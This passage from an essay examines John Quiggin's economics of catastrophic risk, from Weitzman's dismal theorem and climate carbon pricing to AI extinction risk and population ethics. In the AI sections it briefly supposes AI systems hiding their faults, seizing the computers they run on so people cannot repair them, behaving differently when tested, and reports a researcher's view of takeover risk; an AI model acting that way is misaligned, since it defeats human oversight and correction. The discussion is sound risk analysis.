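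He ran the model for two levels at which greenhouse gases might stabilise, 450 and 550 parts per million (ppm). At 450 ppm, the median case implies a carbon price of about $40 a tonne, but the average over all cases is $116. The worst 5% of cases contribute 31% of that average and the worst 10% contribute nearly half. The next table shows the worst 5%'s share of several totals. The carbon prices are Quiggin's, and the other rows follow from his figures for warming and damage.

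| Share from the worst 5% of cases | 450 ppm | 550 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected warming | 10% | 10% |
| Expected loss of income | 28% | 24% |
| Expected loss of welfare | 31% | 63% |
| Carbon price (the harm from one more tonne) | 31% | 88% |

At 450 ppm, most of the extra weight on the worst outcomes comes from convex damage, and risk aversion adds only a little. At 550 ppm, risk aversion adds more than convex damage does. Income in the worst band falls by 88%, which makes an extra dollar there 73 times as valuable as it would be without climate damage. At the 99th percentile, the same damage function would give a loss of more than 100% of income. So even with a thin tail, the 550 ppm result has the problem Weitzman identified, because it depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail. Quiggin warned that the figures for the worst tenth of cases at 550 ppm were not estimates and only illustrated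 a model "pushed beyond its range of applicability".

Summarising the paper on his blog, Quiggin wrote that around half or more of the expected welfare loss comes from the worst 5% of cases. This matches the paper's results for 550 ppm but overstates those for 450 ppm.

This result also depends on Quiggin's wide range for climate sensitivity. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that sensitivity lies between 2 and 5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. With a normal distribution centred on 3°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, the worst 5% of cases account for about 27% of the welfare loss at 550 ppm in his model, compared with 63% with his wider range. Their share of the loss is still about five times their probability, but it is no longer most of the total.

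### How far Quiggin agrees with Weitzman

Quiggin had discussed Weitzman's argument several times by then. In *Stern and his critics on discounting and climate change* (2007), he described the fat-tailed distributions and the bound based on the value of life, just after discussing rank-dependent weighting. He reported Weitzman's view that a high weight on extreme outcomes may be sensible when people are unsure of something as basic as climate sensitivity. Rank-dependent utility, however, changes the weight given to a known probability, while Weitzman's argument raises the probability of an extreme outcome and keeps expected utility as the decision rule.

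His 2008 paper went further, citing Weitzman and his own work on precaution. Quiggin wrote that the possibility of catastrophe implies that "the only sustainable policies are those that minimise the risk of catastrophic damage". Taken literally, this puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of every other goal. Neither convex damage nor risk aversion supports a rule that strong, and Quiggin did not derive it from the dismal theorem. His practical advice in the same paper, to set up emissions trading and keep long-term targets flexible, was more moderate.

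In *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle* (2013), Quiggin wrote that allowing for catastrophic risks substantially raises the average estimate of losses, which assumes the average is finite. He gave unforeseen hazards as a separate reason to aim for 450 ppm or less, because a lower target leaves more room to respond to them.

Quiggin stated his view most clearly in the 2018 paper. He acknowledged the controversy over the theorem but argued that, even without fat tails, its "central policy implication" holds for climate change, namely that most of the social cost of emissions comes from high values of climate sensitivity. He quoted the economist Robert Pindyck, who wrote in 2011 that "we don't need a fat-tailed probability distribution" to justify insurance against climate change. Pindyck thought it was enough that a catastrophe had a significant probability, even a small one, and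 that averting it or making it less severe would have a large benefit.

Quiggin therefore agrees with Weitzman that the worst cases justify stronger action, but he does not rely on an infinite expected loss. He also does not address Weitzman's more troubling claim, that cost-benefit analysis may be unable to give a reliable number. He offers such a number himself, $116 a tonne, but concedes part of Weitzman's point when he warns about the 550 ppm results.

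Quiggin's argument that uncertainty strengthens the case for action requires only convex damage. The result that the worst cases account for a large share of the carbon price requires convex damage and ordinary risk aversion. Only the claim that the stakes have no finite limit requires a fat tail, and it also requires a utility function whose marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

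### Does the tail swamp everything else?

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted that rare events can matter a great deal but doubted that they overwhelm the analysis. He imagined a planner deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings. The planner first prepares for a once-a-century earthquake, then for rarer and rarer ones. In most cases, the safe distance levels off. Under what Nordhaus called strong tail dominance, it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, and there is no best policy. The dismal theorem describes strong tail dominance, while Quiggin's results for 450 ppm look more like the case where the distance levels off.

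Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone does not guarantee infinite expected marginal utility. Suppose the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k near zero, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. If risk aversion is 2, expected marginal utility is finite when k is above 1 and infinite otherwise. In this example the fat tail is on consumption itself. Weitzman put it on the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme poverty much more likely. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on a technical choice that the evidence can hardly settle.

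Nordhaus's most memorable objection is to the utility function. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay this even when the chance of a collision is one in 10^20. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. Weitzman's floor does this too, so on this point they differ mainly over how much confidence to place in any particular limit.

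Nordhaus added that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but leaves out policy. The benefit of a policy depends on how much it reduces the danger. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would be irrelevant to choosing an asteroid policy, however much damage they would do. This seems to be his strongest point, because it applies even if Weitzman is right about the tail.

Nordhaus's evidence against a fat tail is less persuasive. He argued that data on ancient climates put an upper limit on climate sensitivity, and that past collapses in consumption do not show a fat enough tail. But Weitzman had already replied that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage, because nobody knows what very high temperatures would do to an economy. Past collapses also provide little evidence about an event that would end civilisation, since people survived all of them to record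 the data.

In *High impact, low probability* (2011), Simon Dietz, an economist at the London School of Economics, tested the argument in a climate-economy model called PAGE. He gave fat-tailed distributions to both climate sensitivity and the exponent relating damage to warming, and ran the model 1,000 times. With no new climate policy, damage equalled or exceeded all the world's consumption at some point before 2200 in 5.9% of runs. Stabilising greenhouse gases at about 550 ppm cut this to 1.3%. With the thinner-tailed distributions used in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, damage did not exceed 90% of consumption in any run.

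Dietz then limited the share of consumption that climate change could destroy. As he raised the limit from 75% to almost 100%, the expected welfare cost of climate change rose from 11.7% to 19.5% of present income per person. With the limit at 99%, raising the annual discount rate on future wellbeing from 0.1% to 1.5% cut the welfare cost from 15.5% to 8.4%. Discounting still mattered because catastrophes in PAGE usually come late, although Weitzman had suggested that the debate over discounting might be secondary to the debate over catastrophe.

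The cost levels off at about 20% partly because of how Dietz averaged the runs. He treated the loss in each catastrophic run as approaching 100%, so 59 such runs in 1,000 could add only a limited amount. Expected utility instead averages utilities, and the logarithmic utility function he used for these figures falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. His results therefore show that discounting matters once someone has chosen a limit, but not that the choice of limit stops mattering.

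*Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2021), a later statistical test, examined how fat the tails are in estimates of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. The results were inconclusive. Two of three widely used models did not support the theorem, the third did at low discount rates, and the published estimates taken together could not rule it out. In *Fat-tailed uncertainty in the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2011), Weitzman had argued that other mathematical structures would give similar conclusions, and wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Quiggin's calculation supports some of those ideas, but not the claim that the stakes have no limit.

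### Other hazards with catastrophic tails

If a catastrophic tail justifies extraordinary spending on climate change, it might justify the same for many other hazards. Weitzman's own list of such hazards includes biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". Dietz reports that Nordhaus, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, observed that governments spend only a few million dollars a year studying asteroids and let research in biotechnology and nanotechnology continue despite the risks. This could mean that society does not place an enormous value on avoiding tiny risks of catastrophe, or that it neglects these risks.

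Weitzman answered that each hazard may deserve its own analysis, and that the existence of others is no reason to ignore climate change. He also thought people know more about some of the other hazards. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and he put the chance of a climate cataclysm over two centuries at roughly 10,000 times the chance of a very large impact. He worried less about genetically modified crops because countless mutations have already undergone natural selection. He admitted that his ranking might be "little more than raw intuition", and compared only these two hazards with climate change in any detail.

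His answer leaves a budget problem when society faces several hazards. In his example, society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended life. If it faced two such hazards, it would pay about 83% to remove either one, but only 91% to remove both. The two separate payments would add up to more than its total consumption, and with half a dozen hazards the excess would be much larger. Society would therefore have to compare how much risk each dollar removes, which depends on the available policies as well as on the size of the tail.

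Sunstein's objection to precaution applies here too, because climate policies may themselves carry a small risk of catastrophe. Weitzman raised this problem for nuclear power, geoengineering and storing carbon in the ocean floor, and said he did not know the full answer. If both acting and not acting could lead to unlimited losses, the dismal theorem gives no way to rank them.

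## What has Quiggin said about AI catastrophe, and how do his theories apply to it?

Weitzman counted runaway computer systems among the hazards that might have catastrophic tails. Quiggin has written about AI mainly as an economic forecaster, and he does not appear to have applied his theories of choice to human extinction caused by AI. Any such application is therefore an inference from his work.

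### Quiggin's forecasts about AI

Quiggin took up the subject in 2005, after the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book predicting that computers would soon far surpass human minds, an event Kurzweil called the singularity. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Quiggin took only one of Kurzweil's arguments seriously, the appeal to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The economic effect of cheaper computing depends on how strongly demand responds to the price. If demand responds strongly, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and more of it grows as fast as computing does. If demand responds weakly, the share shrinks and computing eventually adds almost nothing to growth. Growth stays at about 3% a year only in the narrow case between the two.

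Quiggin did not know how likely the fast case was, but pointed out that even a small probability of it would make a big difference to the average forecast. He mentioned growth of 70% a year, the rate of technical progress in digital communications since about 1990. A 1% chance of five years at that rate, with 3% a year otherwise, raises expected growth over the five years from 16% to 29%. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), he concluded that the possibility was worth planning for, although he still regarded the singularity as science fiction. He later reasoned about climate change in much the same way, although the unlikely outcome he considered in 2005 was a boom.

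Quiggin has come closest to discussing an AI catastrophe in one sentence of a 2024 RenewEconomy article about electricity, *AI won't use as much electricity as we are told*. He wrote that "no one can tell" if such a catastrophe is coming or what form it might take, and that people find a power shortage easier to understand. He compared the alarm about electricity, not the fear of an apocalypse, with the panic over Y2K, the fault that many people expected to disable computers on 1 January 2000. He also thought the AI boom was probably already reaching a plateau.

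In *Not so deep thoughts about Deep AI* (2025), Quiggin judged OpenAI's research tool as good as a competent research assistant, but he expected no radical change and thought the boom would probably collapse. *Ravens and robots* (2026) describes language models as continuing a trend in research tools that dates from about 1970. In *AI Electricity use* (2026), he predicted that the rush to build giant data centres would fade because customers would not pay enough to justify it.

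AI capabilities have not plateaued as predicted. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Quiggin's forecasts were mostly about spending and profits, and AI systems could be dangerous even if investment fell.

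We also can't tell much from his forecasts about how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. He is admitting ignorance when he says "No one can tell", and in his 2004 paper on precaution he argued that calculations tend to be most over-optimistic about the problems people understand least.

### When extinction is not the worst outcome

If extinction is the worst possible outcome, a pessimist in the rank-dependent sense will give up more to prevent it than an expected utility maximizer would. But a future where a dictatorship uses AI to keep billions of people in misery might be worse than extinction.

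The philosopher Richard Pettigrew built an argument on this possibility in *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022). Using Buchak's version of the theory, he argued that someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing and is risk-averse enough should prefer hastening extinction to preventing it, because survival could lead to a vast and miserable future as well as a vast and happy one.

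Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 20% chance of a wonderful future worth 100, a 5% chance of a terrible one worth −200, and a 75% chance of one worth 0, in which good and bad cancel out. Extinction is also worth 0. A policy that removes a 10% risk of extinction would raise the overall chance of the wonderful future from 18% to 20% and of the terrible one from 4.5% to 5%. The table uses the weighting functions from the earlier discussion of rare disasters.

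| Weighting function | Value without the policy | Value with the policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 9.0 | 10.0 | +1.0 |
| Pessimistic, 1 − (1 − p)² | −14.4 | −15.5 | −1.1 |
| Inverse S, c = 0.69 | 10.4 | 10.8 | +0.4 |

The pessimist rejects the policy because, for them, an extra half a percentage point of risk of a terrible future outweighs an extra two percentage points of chance of a wonderful one. Someone with inverse-S weights accepts it because they overweight the chances of both futures. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore requires pessimistic weights, and the inverse-S weights that experiments most often find may not be pessimistic enough.

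It also depends on valuing extinction at zero, which leaves out the deaths of everyone alive at the time. If those deaths make extinction worse than about −6.3 on this scale, the pessimist supports the policy after all. Eight billion deaths may be too small a part of the total to make that difference for someone who adds up trillions of future lives, but they are most of what is at stake for someone who cares mainly about people alive now.

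A pessimist can also try to prevent the terrible future directly. If humanity survives, reducing the chance of that future from 5% to 4% is worth about 3.5 in this example, even if the risk of extinction stays at 10%. If someone knows how to do this, it is a much better use of effort than hastening extinction.

Other readers will take the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is wrong, though it does not show which one. Quiggin would presumably reject the premise that total wellbeing is what matters, but not necessarily the extra concern for bad outcomes. In a comment under *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), he accepted averages that give more weight to the worst-off people, and noted that his work on uncertainty is about this kind of weighting. A future full of misery would score very badly on such an average.

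### Y2K and fixing things when they fail

In his 2005 academic paper *The Y2K Scare*, Quiggin judged that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent worldwide preparing for Y2K had been unproductive or misdirected. In his 2024 article, he calls the alternative "fix on failure", which means repairing faults when they appear instead of paying to prevent them all in advance. He also argued that if the danger had been real, widespread failures would have appeared well before 2000.

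Fix on failure suits faults that people can see, that don't spread, and that someone can repair before they do much harm. Many date faults were like this. A wrong date on an invoice is easy to notice, need not affect another company's payroll, and does little damage before a programmer corrects it.

Some AI failures are just as manageable, including one that Quiggin experienced. His January 2026 blog post *Utilitarianism* included a quotation attributed to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. When a reader asked where it came from, Quiggin could not find it, assumed that an AI tool had made it up, and deleted it. The error was visible, and removing it left the rest of the post intact.

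Fix on failure is riskier with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, because by the time someone notices an error, other work may depend on it. Replying to a comment on his June 2026 post, Quiggin wrote that people can check a language model's work as they go, but that with agents "the errors just propagate". He was explaining why businesses might not pay much for agents.

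The policy does not work at all if a system hides its faults or if nobody can undo the harm. If an AI system helped someone release an engineered virus, correcting the system afterwards would not stop the virus from spreading. If a system had taken control of the computers it ran on, people might no longer be able to repair it. Copies of one model may also share a flaw and fail in many places at once.

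Quiggin's argument about early failures is also weaker for AI. The Y2K date fault was the same in 1998 as in 2000, so systems that handled future dates could reveal it early. A dangerous AI system might depend on abilities that earlier systems lacked, and their good record would then be little evidence that it was safe. Developers can make some of these failures repairable by provoking them in isolated tests. In Grant and Quiggin's terms, the test then includes a fallback, but only if the isolation holds and the system behaves in the test as it would outside.

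### How low should the bar be?

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticising a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. Price argued that wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it, so the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who want to dismiss it. He did not argue that a catastrophe was likely. Quiggin reached a similar view about the burden of proof for risky projects.

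Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned about the seals in the booster rockets six months earlier, and they opposed the launch the night before because of the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed for the inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* is also a case where fix on failure could not work, because the crew had no means of escape.

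Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. The principle itself does not specify a number. If the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, NASA's target for seven people implies a limit of about one in 100 trillion for eight billion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and almost any catastrophe someone can imagine would be more likely than that. The principle is convincing as a reason to investigate, because the effort is small compared with the possible loss. It is a weaker guide to large expenditures, because whether they are justified also depends on how much they would reduce the risk.

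Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, questioned a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. They argued that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. Price rejected a choice between the two concerns, because regulation has to deal with both. Who controls AI also matters to Pettigrew's argument, since oppressive rule is one way a future could be worse than extinction.

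Delaying AI also has drawbacks. Suppose a one-year delay means that one million people die whom better medicine would have saved. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the expected number of lives saved exceeds one million if the delay lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If 10 million people would die because of the delay, the threshold is 1 in 800. The pessimistic weighting function would roughly halve both thresholds.

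Delay is also not clearly the secure option that Grant and Quiggin's strong precautionary principle requires. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, delay could bring its own bad surprises.

### What carries over from climate change

Quiggin's 2018 calculation relied on a probability distribution for climate sensitivity and on a damage function. Researchers have neither for AI, because they have no record of earlier encounters with machines more capable than people and no agreed quantity equivalent to temperature.

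Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how the estimator divides up the problem. Some philosophers picture humanity's safety as several layers of protection, all of which must fail before a catastrophe happens. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give a higher probability of doom than such a model first suggests, because of how the layers relate to one another. For example, if four layers each have an even chance of failing, the risk is 1 in 16 if they fail independently, but 1 in 2 if the same cause defeats them all. Grossi also separates risk from uncertainty, a difference that a single probability of doom can hide.

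Quiggin's model relies heavily on convex damage, which applies only partly to AI risk. Uncertainty about the size of AI accidents raises the expected loss if large accidents do disproportionately more harm than small ones. But extinction is a single outcome that cannot get worse, so the expected loss from it depends only on its probability and on how bad it is. Climate policy also has a natural unit to tax, the tonne of carbon dioxide. No one has found a similar unit for AI risk, and an extra unit of computing power might go into a dangerous system or a harmless one.

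Economists can argue for public action without a damage function. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh used AI as his first case study of extinction risk. He argued that markets and governments are likely to invest too little in reducing such risks, because much of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries. His argument applies to AI as much as to climate change, though it does not determine how much a government should spend.

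Some AI researchers think the probability is not small. In a lecture reported by Forbes Australia (*'Sock puppets'*, November 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Takeover need not mean extinction. If he is right, ordinary expected utility justifies a very large effort, without fat tails or extra weight on small probabilities.

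Rank dependence could even weaken the case. With the inverse-S function above, cutting the risk of the worst outcome from 30% to 20% is worth about 0.7 times as much as under expected utility, compared with 1.5 times as much with the pessimistic function. Christiano and people who expect a plateau disagree about the evidence on AI, and a theory of how to weight probabilities cannot resolve that disagreement.

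### Whose lives count?

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Under total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest sum of wellbeing, the second loss can be vastly larger than the first. Quiggin rejected this way of counting in his 2023 post, using the example of a family deciding whether to have another child. He argued that the child's welfare would count equally with everyone else's if it were born, but that otherwise there would be nobody whose welfare was missing. He concluded that a society should aim for the highest average welfare, and saw no sense in giving weight to people who will never exist.

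In *Utilitarianism*, Quiggin traced the opposite view to Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He called longtermism, the idea that improving the far future is a key moral priority, a "bizarre" result of that view, because he took longtermism to mean having as many descendants as possible so long as total welfare rises.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that longtermism does not depend on total utilitarianism. He also defended giving weight to potential people, arguing that anyone who is glad a happy child exists should, to be consistent, think beforehand that the child's existence would be good. He doubted that the early utilitarians would have approved if everyone agreed to have no children so that the last generation could consume slightly more. In the comments on Chappell's post, Quiggin answered that actual and potential people are different. He said that parents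 who don't regret any of their children can still reasonably think they would have fewer if they could start over.

Quiggin's answer works well for family size but is harder to apply to extinction. In a 2023 comment, he wrote that he wanted to exclude only people who will not exist under a given choice. Under most climate policies, there will be future people to consider. If humanity dies out, there will be none, so on a strict reading their absence is not a loss. A looser reading would include the descendants people now expect to have. In the 2026 discussion, the philosopher Chris Bertram objected that policies affect who is born, so there is no clear line between actual and hypothetical children.

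The next table shows how much the choice matters, assuming eight billion people alive now, 130 million births a year, and equal weight for every life.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected loss from a 1% risk | Expected loss from a one-in-a-billion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 80 million | 8 |
| Also those born in the next century | 21 billion | 210 million | 21 |
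| Also those born in the next million years | 130 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 130,000 |

If the probability of extinction is 1%, the risk to people alive now is enough to make it a major public concern, so Quiggin and Chappell could support many of the same policies. If the probability is one in a billion, the case for spending much to prevent extinction depends almost entirely on counting potential people. Quiggin's position therefore counts most against arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous future population.

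Future people might still matter on his view if the average covers everyone who ever lives. Quiggin expects that a gradually shrinking population could enjoy steadily rising living standards. Extinction would then lower the average by removing the better lives to come. The loss would depend on how much better those lives would have been, and it could never exceed the gap between their average welfare and ours, however many people there might have been.
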